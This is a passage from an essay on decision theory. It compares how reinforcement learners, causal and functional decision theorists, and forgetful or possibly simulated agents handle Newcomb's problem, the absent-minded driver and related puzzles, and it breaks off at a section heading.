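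An averaging learner stores the average reward of each act after each observation. It normally takes the act with the highest average, and one time in a hundred it tries the other. If it starts with p at one half and plays 10,000 rounds, it sees about 5,000 full boxes. In half of those rounds it takes box B alone and gets $1,000,000, and in the other half it takes both and gets $1,001,000. Over all the rounds it averages $500,750. Taking both boxes now has the higher recorded average by $1,000, so the learner switches, and p falls to 0.01. In the next 10,000 rounds it sees only about 100 full boxes and averages about $11,000. If it stops experimenting, it never sees a full box again and gets $1,000 a round.

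The averaging learner can't correct this from its records, because every figure in them is accurate. Taking both boxes does bring $1,000 more when the box is full, but the records don't include how often the box is full.

A policy searcher learns differently. It fixes a value of p for 1,000 rounds, notes the average of all its rewards, tries another value and keeps the better one. The average it is measuring is

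p × [1,000,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000p − 1,000p²

This is $500,750 when p is 0.5 and $600,640 when p is 0.6. It keeps rising until it reaches $1,000,000 when p is 1, so the policy searcher learns to take box B alone.

Both learners face the same predictor and get the same money for the same acts, but they assign credit for the reward differently. The averaging learner credits the act it took after a given observation, which amounts to ex post evaluation with observed averages in place of probabilities. The policy searcher credits its whole policy, which amounts to ex ante evaluation. So the rewards don't favour either standpoint until someone chooses a rule for assigning credit. The policy searcher ends up far richer, but as with evolution, that doesn't show which choice is rational.

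The policy searcher's success also does not favour FDT in particular. The policy searcher sets p before the predictor samples it, so a higher p causes more full boxes, and an updateless CDT agent would also choose a high p. As with CDT, the result depends on when the predictor takes its sample. If it samples an old copy of the policy, which takes box B alone with probability q, the average is 1,000 + 1,000,000q − 1,000pq. This falls as p rises, so the policy searcher learns to take both boxes too.

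Counting later rewards as well as the present one would not lead the averaging learner to take box B alone. The contents of the next box depend on the policy and not on today's act, so the same future follows both acts. Counting later rewards would make a difference if the predictor went by the learner's record, and filled the box only if the learner had left box A behind the last time it saw a full box. By taking both boxes when box B was full, the learner would then lose every later million. Taking box B alone would be better even ex post for a learner that valued each round at more than a thousandth of the one before. But that advantage would come from a good reputation, which the disputed cases exclude.

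### Learning by policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods look more like the policy searcher. The learner directly adjusts the probabilities in its policy to raise its overall average reward, using an estimate of how fast that average would change if p rose slightly.

The ordinary estimate uses only the acts the learner took. On a full box, it multiplies the reward by 1/p if the learner took box B alone, and by −1/(1 − p) if it took both. Rounds with an empty box add nothing, since p plays no part in what the learner does there. On average the estimate is therefore

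p × [1,000,000 − 1,001,000] = −1,000p

The true slope, from the formula for the average reward, is

1,000,000 − 2,000p = (1,000,000 − 1,000p) − 1,000p

The ordinary estimate includes only the last term, the money the learner gives up by leaving box A behind when box B is already full. It omits the term in brackets, the gain from finding box B full more often. When p is one half, the true slope is +999,000 and the estimate is −500. An ordinary policy-gradient learner therefore drifts towards taking both boxes, like the averaging learner. Its drift slows as p falls because it learns only from full boxes and sees fewer of them.

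In most problems the estimate is complete, because the policy affects the world only through the learner's acts. Researchers on performative reinforcement learning study the exceptions, such as a recommendation system that changes what its users like. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Mandal and colleagues, distinguishes two goals for the learner. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most reward when each policy is judged in the environment it produces. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that the stable policy produces.

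The distinction between optimal and stable policies closely matches the one between ex ante and ex post evaluation. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the optimal policy is to take only box B, which earns $1,000,000 a round. The only stable value of p is zero, which earns $1,000. At any higher value, box B is sometimes full, and taking both boxes would then earn more. At zero, box B is always empty, and while it stays empty the learner can't earn more by changing what it would do with a full one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a randomised policy earns more than the stable one.

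The calculation for Newcomb's boxes is an instance of a general result. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the ordinary policy-gradient formula measures the slope of expected reward with the environment held fixed, and that a policy is locally stable exactly when this slope offers no improvement. He also gives a learning method that approaches local stability however abruptly the environment responds to the policy. At the transparent boxes, though, this method leads the learner to $1,000 a round.

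Other researchers want the policy that earns the larger sum. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the stable policies reached by earlier methods as suboptimal and calls for an algorithm that finds the optimal one. Mandal notes that the known guarantees for reaching optimal policies need extra assumptions about the problem.

The repair is easy with this predictor because its draw comes from the learner's own policy. The learner could credit that draw with the round's reward as if it were one of its own acts. This adds 1,000,000 − 1,000p to the estimate on average, which is the missing term. Such a learner would count the output of its function wherever it was computed, much as an FDT agent does. But it would need access to the result of the predictor's draw, which is unlikely to be available outside a laboratory.

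### What value-based learners can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves general results about learners that assign values to acts. It starts with an example about self-driving cars. Suppose a company tests a car by choosing at random each day whether it drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving does better because the car has fewer accidents. The company then adopts careful driving as a policy for all its cars. Other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of them, so journeys take much longer than the test of individual acts suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears too.

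To model such cases, Bell and colleagues let the rewards and the next situation depend directly on the learner's policy as well as on its action. In their version of the ordinary Newcomb problem, the learner takes one box with probability p, and box B holds 10 with the same probability. Taking both boxes always adds 5. The average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take one box.

Their main theorem concerns learners whose value estimates become accurate and who eventually take almost only the acts they value most. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning that, given that the learner follows it, every act it uses is at least as good as any alternative. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The theorem covers several standard learning methods, provided the learner keeps trying every act.

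Ratifiability resembles the ratification that Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT agents don't need. Philosophers argue for ratification from examples, whereas these learners end up satisfying it because learning moves them away from any other policy. That explains why their behaviour resembles a CDT agent's, but it doesn't support ratifiability as a standard of rationality, since the result follows from crediting rewards to acts.

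A learner that stops experimenting can be an exception to this result. If it always takes one box and never tries taking both, it never discovers the extra reward, so it can keep taking one box indefinitely. It then does better only because it doesn't know about that reward.

Another of their examples shows how badly a ratifiable policy can do. A learner chooses between two acts, and the first earns a bonus of 1. The learner also loses 100 times the square of the difference between its probability of choosing the first act and one half. The best policy chooses the first act 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.50. But the first act is better by 1 under every policy, so a learner that assigns credit to individual acts comes to choose it every time and gets −24.

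When several policies are ratifiable, the learner may settle on a poor one. In a coordination game against an opponent who uses the same policy, each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, so a learner may settle on b. In other problems, crediting acts does no harm. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, choosing each move a third of the time.

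### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues also show that a learner may never settle on a policy. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted the man's policy and will be waiting in the city where he expects to find him. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act it values most can't follow that policy, so it never settles.

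Other learners choose acts with probabilities that vary smoothly with the acts' estimated values, and over time they increasingly favor the acts with the highest estimates. In a variant of the problem in which Aleppo is somewhat safer, the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. In simulations, these learners reliably found that policy if their choices shifted toward the highest estimates slowly enough.

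Slowness isn't always enough for a learner to settle on a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. They prove that learners of this broad kind almost surely never settle there, because any learner that comes close tends to move away again. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when a loss is ten times as large as a win and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. In their simulations, a learner that nearly always took the act with the highest estimated value kept switching between moves, at longer and longer intervals.

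In Death in Damascus, the best policy is also the ratifiable one, so ex ante and ex post evaluation agree on it, but such a learner still fails there. A learner's failure to reach the best policy therefore doesn't always show that it evaluates from the wrong standpoint.

### When the predictor foresees the act itself

Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) seems to contradict the result on Newcomb's problem that he co-authored with Bell, but both results are right. The 2018 paper considers a learner that follows what psychologists call the law of effect, doing whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld shows that such a learner behaves like an EDT agent, so it takes one box.

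In Newcomb's problem, what a learner comes to choose can depend on what the predictor forecasts. Suppose the predictor foresees each act with 99% accuracy, even when the learner picks that act at random. The rounds in which the learner takes one box are then mostly the rounds with the million in it. The average rewards match those an EDT agent would calculate, so even a learner that simply averages the rewards from each act takes one box. If the predictor can foresee only the probabilities, the box is full equally often whichever act the learner draws, and taking both always averages $1,000 more. Bell and colleagues think this second assumption is more realistic for computer programs, whose code may reveal how likely they are to do something without revealing the random numbers they will use.

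An early experiment supports the evidential result. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen tested simple, unmodified learners on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In both, the learners came to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Mayer and colleagues suggest borrowing from causal decision theory when designers don't want this behavior.

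With visible boxes, a predictor who foresees each act is no longer enough to make the averaging learner take one box. The learner keeps separate records for full and empty boxes, and after a full box, taking both averages $1,001,000. If it pooled all the rounds, it would be back in the closed-box problem, where it would take one box and do better, just as an EDT agent does better with a blindfold. The phrase "similar problems" in the law of effect therefore leaves the choice of standpoint open, since a learner that treats every encounter with the predictor as similar learns to choose differently from one that groups full-box rounds separately.

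The results so far are:

| What the learner credits | Box B closed, predictor foresees each act | Box B closed, predictor samples the policy | Box B visible, predictor samples the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, by its average reward | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The act, by the ordinary policy gradient | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The whole policy | One box | One box | One box |

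### Scoring whole policies

Only the learner that scores whole policies takes one box throughout, and an early evolutionary model gives a similar result. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (2001; journal version 2003), Albert and Heiner match predictors at random with people of two types. "Backtrackers" take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, and so take one box. The others ignore it and take both. If the predictors can tell the types apart, evolution favours the backtrackers. Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. That is plausible, because a person's type exists before the prediction and can help to cause it.

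*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a program on a closed-box Newcomb problem with $1 in box A and $10 or nothing in box B. The program calculates the expected reward of a range of policies, each a probability of taking one box, and chooses the best. If the predictor's accuracy is α, raising the probability of taking one box by a small amount changes the expected reward by 10(2α − 1) − 1 times that amount, so taking one box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The program switched at that accuracy.

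This test provides little evidence about learning, however. Aryal and colleagues point out that the program had nothing to learn, because they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The test shows what an agent that scores whole policies will choose once it understands the problem. It is harder to tell whether an agent can discover from its rewards alone that its policy affects what the boxes contain.

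When an observation rules out some possible histories, the program adds their expected value to a running total, so that its later choices stay consistent with its ex ante evaluation. The total makes a difference only when the program has several hypotheses and evaluates each policy by the least favourable of them. With a single precise hypothesis, a final rescaling removes the total and leaves ordinary updating.

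### When the reward already contains a verdict

In all these examples the reward was the money in the boxes. If a person instead decides on the reward after judging the learner's act, her own decision theory can affect what the learner learns.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer. He assumes the agent already has beliefs about the world and leaves out how it learned them. He compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. In one, the overseer sees how much money the agent got and bases the score on that. The agent's own decision theory determines its choice, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one.

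In the other version, someone invests the money out of sight, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, so she has to estimate how much it got. If she estimates as an EDT agent would, she scores taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. If she estimates as a CDT agent would, she always scores taking both $1,000 higher than taking one. The agent wants the higher score, so it takes one box in the first case and both in the second, whichever theory it follows.

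Oesterheld deliberately leaves aside the difference between choosing policies ex ante and choosing single acts, but his point extends to it. Suppose an averaging learner sees a full box B, and an overseer scores its act by the ex ante value of the corresponding policy. With an accurate predictor, leaving box A behind scores far higher than taking both boxes, so the learner learns to leave box A behind even though it credits the score only to the act. If the overseer had scored the act by the money the learner took home, the learner would have learned to take both.

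## Imperfect recall and beliefs about which moment it is

A learner that credits single acts can come to leave box A behind because of an overseer's scores, and an agent's beliefs might lead her to do the same. If she doesn't know which of several moments she is in, because she forgets or because a predictor may be simulating her, the act that looks best after she updates may be the one the best policy requires. She would then reach the ex ante verdict by ex post reasoning.

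### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Any rule he adopts in the bar will therefore apply at both exits.

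Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. He does better if he leaves the matter to chance. Let p be the probability that he drives on at each junction. Then

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3. The best plan is therefore to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

Now he reaches a junction. Over 300 trips with this plan, he would reach the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times, so he gives a credence of 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he reconsiders his plan, for this junction and any later one. A new value of p is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first junction and 4(1 − p) + p if he is at the second, so he wants to maximise

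0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

His expected payoff at the intersection is highest when p is 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. He now wants to exit with twice the probability he planned at each intersection, although the new plan was worth only 1 when he was at the bar.

Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because his preferences hadn't changed and he had learned nothing, having known all along that he would reach a junction. He would revise the new plan too. If he drove on only a third of the time, he would seldom reach the second junction, so his credence in being at the first should rise to 3/4, and the best probability of driving on would then be 1/2. The only plan he would not revise in this way is to drive on with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when evaluated at the bar.

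### Choosing one turn at a time

The driver assumed that he was choosing for both junctions. Suppose instead that he takes himself to be choosing only this turn, and expects to follow the plan at the other junction. With his credence of 3/5, the options are worth

Exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Drive on: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein give this calculation and thank Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that helped shape it. They also prove that every ex ante optimal strategy passes the same test.

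Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, concluded that "there is no paradox or inconsistency". They argued that the driver can determine only what he does at his current junction. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that this is one reasonable assumption among several. They asked why a driver who changes his mind should not treat that as evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

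This is the same dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists, although nobody is predicting what the driver will do. LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that his two decisions are correlated only because of his poor memory.

### Counting junctions or counting trips

The credence of 3/5 also needs defending, since the driver in the bar was certain that he would start at the first junction. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, show that such a change in belief can be harmless. A passenger can't tell two junctions apart, and his car exits at each with probability one half. At the start, he thinks the chance of passing both is 1/4. At a junction he thinks it is 1/3, because he may already have passed one. If someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 when the car passes both, he refuses it at the start and buys it at a junction. Buying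 is reasonable, because if he buys at every junction he has two tickets whenever he wins, and he gains $5 on average.

Philosophers discuss this issue through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" count wakings and answer 1/3. "Halvers" say that she already knew she would wake, so she has no reason to move from 1/2.

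A thirder at the junction counts arrivals, as the driver did. A halver divides the probability of each trip equally among the junctions on it. A third of the driver's trips end at the first exit and the rest reach both junctions, so the halver's credence in being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If he follows CDT, he thinks driving on is worth 1.67 and exiting 1.33, so he abandons the plan.

An EDT agent treats this choice as settling both turns. Each way of forming credences leads to the best plan under one theory and to a slightly worse one under the other:

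| How he forms his credence | CDT driver's stable probability of driving on | Worth from the bar | EDT driver's best probability of driving on | Worth from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts junctions (thirder) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Counts trips (halver) | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

A commenter on a LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, found the figure of 0.53 and explained that an EDT agent who counts junctions counts a trip past both of them twice, though the trip has only one payoff. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halving, the two combinations under which the ex ante optimal strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that the agent has no reason to depart from it when the time comes.

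Piccione and Rubinstein had already found that halving can cost an agent money. Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A halver who evaluates each bet separately accepts. She gains $1.10 on heads but loses $2 on tails, because she wakes twice and accepts each time. An EDT halver recognizes that on tails she will accept both bets if she accepts one, so she refuses. A bad result in such a case may therefore come from the beliefs or from the decision theory.

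### Why the plan survives, and when a worse one does

The CDT driver's success is no accident of the payoffs. If he expects to drive on with probability p, he is at the first junction with credence 1/(1 + p), and driving on is better than exiting by

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of the plan's value as he calculated it in the bar, and the denominator is the average number of junctions he reaches. He can therefore use his comparison at the junction to work out which way to adjust the plan.

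Building on Piccione and Rubinstein's proof, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022 the general result that a CDT agent who counts moments as a thirder does can endorse a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value. The best policy always meets this condition, but a worse one can too, such as the poorer act that a learner could settle on in the previous section's coordination game. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) uses an example with three awakenings and no coin to show that a forgetful agent's causally optimal choices can produce a poor total even when nobody disputes the credences.

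The agent must also be able to randomise, because otherwise no policy would be stable. If the driver could not randomise, his best plan would be to always drive on. But at a junction he would then think it equally likely that he was at either one, so exiting would seem to be worth 2 and driving on only 1.

He could avoid all this by recalling or recalculating his plan at each junction and following it, as the LessWrong post recommends. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise call commitment to the ex ante optimum "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The calculation at the junction is interesting because a causal decision theorist may accept it without first agreeing to evaluate ex ante.

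### The agent who may be a simulation

Tewolde and colleagues note that a simulated agent can resemble a forgetful one, because the real agent has no access to what the simulation saw. Suppose Newcomb's predictor decides whether to fill box B by simulating the agent in such detail that she can't tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose too that, simulated or real, she wants the real person to get the money. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal, among others, have argued that a CDT agent may then have reason to take only box B.

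If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, which is worth $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her $1,000. With a credence of one half in each possibility, one-boxing is therefore better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. It is still better if her credence in being the simulation is only 0.1%.

Cooper and colleagues contrast an agent who is unsure whether she is simulated or real, and so thinks she controls either the prediction or the real choice, with an FDT agent, who thinks she controls both. With a perfect predictor, the FDT agent calculates that one-boxing is better by $999,000, exactly twice the advantage that the other agent calculates.

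The argument also works when the boxes are visible. Suppose the predictor works as in the previous section, by first showing a full box B to a copy of the agent. If she one-boxes with probability p, there is always one simulated sighting of a full box, and a real one with probability p. A thirder who sees a full box therefore has a credence of 1/(1 + p) in being the simulation. For her, taking only box B is better by

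(1,000,000 − 2,000p) / (1 + p)

This is positive for every p, so she leaves box A. The numerator is the slope that the policy searcher followed, and her credence that she is the simulation adds the term that the ordinary policy gradient omits.

Counterfactual mugging comes out the same way if, after heads, Omega simulates telling the agent that the coin landed tails. On hearing "tails", she gives equal credence to being the real agent after tails and the simulated agent after heads. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, which is Nesov's ex ante figure. She has updated on everything she heard, but it doesn't tell her how the coin landed. (Omega's honesty then has to cover only what he tells real people.)

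### Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem

Cooper and colleagues ask whether every Newcomb-like problem allows such a treatment, since a predictor may be fallible and may not run simulations at all. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, they suggest imagining that he tosses a coin. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates the agent and copies her choice. The problem then has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one choice after heads and two after tails. A thirder has credence 1/3 that she is the simulation, and she expects about $332,667 more from one-boxing.

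In general, they describe each predictor, twin or other relevant part of the environment by a dependence function. This gives the probabilities of its acts for every policy the agent might have. They then represent the dependence in several ways:

- An exact model treats the predictor as sampling the agent's acts some number of times and responding to the samples. It works only if the dependence function is a polynomial that one can write with no negative coefficients.
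- A series of approximate models uses more and more samples. It works if the dependence function is continuous, that is, has no jumps. Some series of policies that CDT endorses in these models then approaches the ex ante optimal policies.
- A local model need only be accurate for small changes to the policy the agent expects to follow. It works if the dependence function is differentiable, that is, has a well-defined slope.

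Their most general method, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", drops the simulations. The agent counts the moments at which each part of the environment acts, as a thirder would, but gives more weight to parts that respond more strongly to her policy. She also has beliefs about how, if she is one of these parts, her act changes what that part does.

The main theorem states that, when the dependence functions are differentiable, CDT with these beliefs endorses a policy π if and only if

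∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a

The left-hand side is the rate at which ex ante expected utility changes as she shifts her policy towards a. No shift can improve the best policy, so CDT always endorses that policy. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to agents with several possible observations by applying it to each observation separately.

One of their own examples shows how much else passes the test. Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who wakes twice without remembering and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Cooperating costs Dorothea 2, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her. On each waking, Theodora in effect runs three simulations of Dorothea, and does what most of them do with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore gives a credence of 6/7 to being a simulation. CDT endorses three policies:

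| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy there is and the middle one is the worst. CDT endorses the worst because the slope is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill. (The paper's formula for the ex ante value omits a square, but the probabilities are right.)

The theorem also assumes that the agent and the parts of the environment randomise independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that the theorem needs this assumption. It also excludes a predictor who reads the agent's probabilities and fills the box only if she is certain to one-box, because his behaviour changes abruptly when her probability of one-boxing falls even slightly below 1.

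For some problems with jumps, they prove that no reasonable beliefs lead CDT to endorse the best policy. To have reasonable beliefs, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and believe that her act makes the copy more likely to do the same. She must also give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

### Where the credences come from

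For the driver, this looks like a real reconciliation. His credence of 3/5 is the proportion of his arrivals that are at the first junction, and someone who had never heard of the calculation at the bar could accept it for that reason. A halver would dispute it, but for reasons unrelated to whether to evaluate ex ante. With this credence, CDT supports the plan without the assumption that he ought to keep to it.

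Something similar holds if a predictor really runs conscious simulations indistinguishable from the agent. Whether she might be one is then a factual question. But the answer depends on how the predictor works, unlike the ex ante verdict on one-boxing. As in Bomb, the argument fails if he merely studied her past choices. If she learned that simulated boxes are always green and saw that hers were red, she would know she was real. She would then take both boxes, just as Schwarz, who is sure he is real, would pay the blackmailer.

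Cooper and colleagues avoid these gaps by letting the agent identify with anything whose behaviour depends on her policy. They suggest that if something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself. That is reasonable for a perfect replica, but their method requires much more. In their example of twins who wear differently coloured shoes, CDT supports cooperation only if each twin gives some credence to being the other, even though she can see her own shoes. By the same method, an agent who took her policy to be evidence about the smoking lesion would give some credence to being the lesion, and would refrain from smoking, as an EDT agent does.

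The credences are also partly arbitrary. With the 75% predictor, the agent can give a credence of 1/3 to being a simulation whose choice the predictor copies. She can equally give a credence of 1/2 to being his prediction, and believe that one-boxing there raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%. One-boxing is then better by $249,500 instead of $332,667, and CDT endorses the same policy. Infinitely many such combinations of credence and belief are possible, and no evidence she could gather would favour one over another. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they are "looking for beliefs that *justify* good policies, not simply for good policies themselves".

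A causal decision theorist who is certain she is a person in front of two full boxes can therefore accept the theorem and still take both. To persuade her otherwise, we would have to show that she should hold these beliefs even if she didn't care how the policy scored ex ante. Showing this seems possible for the absent-minded driver and for a good enough simulation. But for a predictor who only reads faces, the reason to hold them seems to be that they make CDT agree with the ex ante policy.

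## Acts, policies and whether the two sides ask the same question

A causal decision theorist who takes both visible boxes can agree that one-boxers end up richer, and a functional decision theorist who leaves box A behind can agree that she could have had another $1,000. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who has written about FDT with Levinstein, thinks both theories are right because they answer different questions. Commenting on a July 2026 post by Elias Schmied, he wrote that CDT is about which act is rational and FDT is about which decision algorithm is rational. People expect the rational algorithm to produce the rational act, but he thinks Newcomb problems show that it doesn't.

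Others reject the separation. Omnizoid, a critic of FDT, had written that decision theories "are not about what kind of agent you want to be". Heighn, who defends FDT, answered "Yes they are" in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 3*. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid listed this first of four remaining disagreements.

### Standards and procedures

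MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives the most careful version of the proposal. MacAskill calls a theory direct about a focal point, such as an act, a motive or a set of rules, if the theory assesses the focal point by its own consequences, and indirect if the theory assesses it by way of something else.

MacAskill also distinguishes a standard of rightness from a procedure for deciding. In chess, the standard is checkmating the other king, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early on and valuing rooks above bishops. Similarly, act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but they may do more good by deciding by rules such as "almost never lie". Someone could act rightly by the utilitarian standard all her life without having heard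 of utilitarianism.

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly look for the best procedure and then call an act right if it conforms to it. CDT and EDT are standards for acts, so he finds it odd to present them and FDT as rivals. He adds that none of the three would be the best procedure for a human, since considering every possible act and state of the world would take years.

The chess comparison fits only part of the dispute. A player who follows a rule against moving her queen early will break it if she sees a forced checkmate that requires the move, because the rule was only a means of winning. An FDT agent in front of a full box knows what each act would pay and still leaves the $1,000, so her policy isn't a shortcut for someone without time to work out the better act.

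### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill proposes to assess everything directly. On his "global" theory, the right act, disposition or rule is the one with the highest expected utility, which he prefers to calculate causally.

In the prisoner's dilemma from Topper's simulations, an agent whose partner is going to cooperate gets 10 by defecting and 7 by cooperating, so defecting is the right act. (MacAskill assumes that the partner would spend the money badly, so the agent needn't feel guilty.) But if people can recognise cooperators and cooperate only with them, a cooperator gets 7 from each encounter and a defector gets 4, so a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. MacAskill would say similar things about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

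He rejects Parfit's phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. On his account, a rational disposition leads to an irrational act.

Global CDT doesn't reproduce all of FDT's verdicts, even for dispositions. MacAskill says an agent has reason to be a cooperator if she will face more dilemmas, if her record affects her later opportunities, or if other people can tell what she is like. None of these applies to a single dilemma against a twin who runs the same code in another room. Her being a cooperator doesn't cause her twin to be one, unless she became one before somebody copied her. Otherwise global CDT gives her no more reason to be a cooperator than to cooperate.

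### Following rules for their own sake

MacAskill compares his reading of FDT with rule-consequentialism in ethics. In Brad Hooker's version, an act that conforms to the best set of rules is right even if another act would have done more good. J. J. C. Smart called this "rule worship" in the 1950s, asking why we should keep a rule when breaking it would do more good, if the point of the rule is the good it does.

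An FDT agent can partly answer this charge, which is strongest when adding an exception would improve the rule, for instance for a promise that nobody else knows about. The FDT agent already chooses among policies that assign a separate act to every observation, including "Take only box B, except when it is full." Against a 99% accurate predictor, that policy averages $10,010, while the best one averages $990,010, so adding the exception wouldn't improve her policy. But once she sees that the box is full, the predictor has already responded to her policy, and keeping to it costs her $1,000.

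Hooker instead defends rule-consequentialism on the ground that it fits our moral convictions better than its rivals do, without starting from the aim of producing the most good. Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily use this defence, because they say that utility "has primacy" and their verdict on Bomb conflicts with most people's convictions.

### One agent in front of a full box

Someone who is deliberating has to do one thing, and having the disposition to leave box A behind means leaving it behind when box B is full. A defender of FDT can therefore complain that MacAskill praises a disposition but condemns the acts that make it up. Dai raised a similar objection to Schmied's post. He thought it made no sense to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational while there might still be a more elegant account of rationality, on which we should simply always do what is rational.

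MacAskill gives the agent in front of the boxes a single answer, which is to take both. But hardly anyone can have the disposition he praises, which is to one-box, and also do the act he thinks right. Nearly everyone with that disposition sees a full box and then, by his standard, acts wrongly by leaving the other box behind. People who would reliably take both boxes seldom see a full one. To meet both standards, a one-boxer would have to lapse when facing the full box, and if the predictor had foreseen the lapse, the box would have been empty.

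This is uncomfortable but consistent. A man may be so honest that he tells the truth even on the rare occasion when a lie would do more good. We can wish he had lied then without wishing he were less honest.

The more serious difficulty is that the praise for the disposition depends on when the agent has it. With a 99% accurate predictor, the figures are:

| What she evaluates | Leaving box A behind | Taking both |
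|---|---|---|
| Her act, now that box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Her disposition from now on | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Her disposition since before the prediction | $990,010 | $11,000 |

If an agent will face no further predictions, the right sort of person for her to be from now on is a two-boxer. The agent in Bomb is in this position, because she knows that she will never meet another predictor. Global CDT recommends the one-boxer's disposition only if she evaluates it from before the prediction. Both sides can evaluate both acts and dispositions, so in the transparent problem they disagree about the standpoint from which to evaluate them.

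Schmied's post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* makes a related complaint about global CDT. If the coin in counterfactual mugging was always going to land tails, a global CDT agent who has learned the result gives heads no weight, even if she is evaluating dispositions. She would still give heads some weight if she used the probabilities she held before the toss.

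Yudkowsky rejects Easwaran's division. In his reply, he said that FDT evaluates the output of a fixed algorithm, an output that the agent is still determining, and denied that it evaluates algorithms as if she could swap one for another. On this account, the agent makes one decision, and its result appears in both her action and the predictor's forecast.

Yudkowsky's reply is convincing when the boxes are closed. The CDT and FDT agents are both evaluating the choice in front of them, and they disagree about what depends on it. The reply isn't enough when the contents are visible, because an agent who evaluates outputs but updates on what she sees also takes both boxes. Yudkowsky needs her to keep her prior as well.

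### Commitment theory

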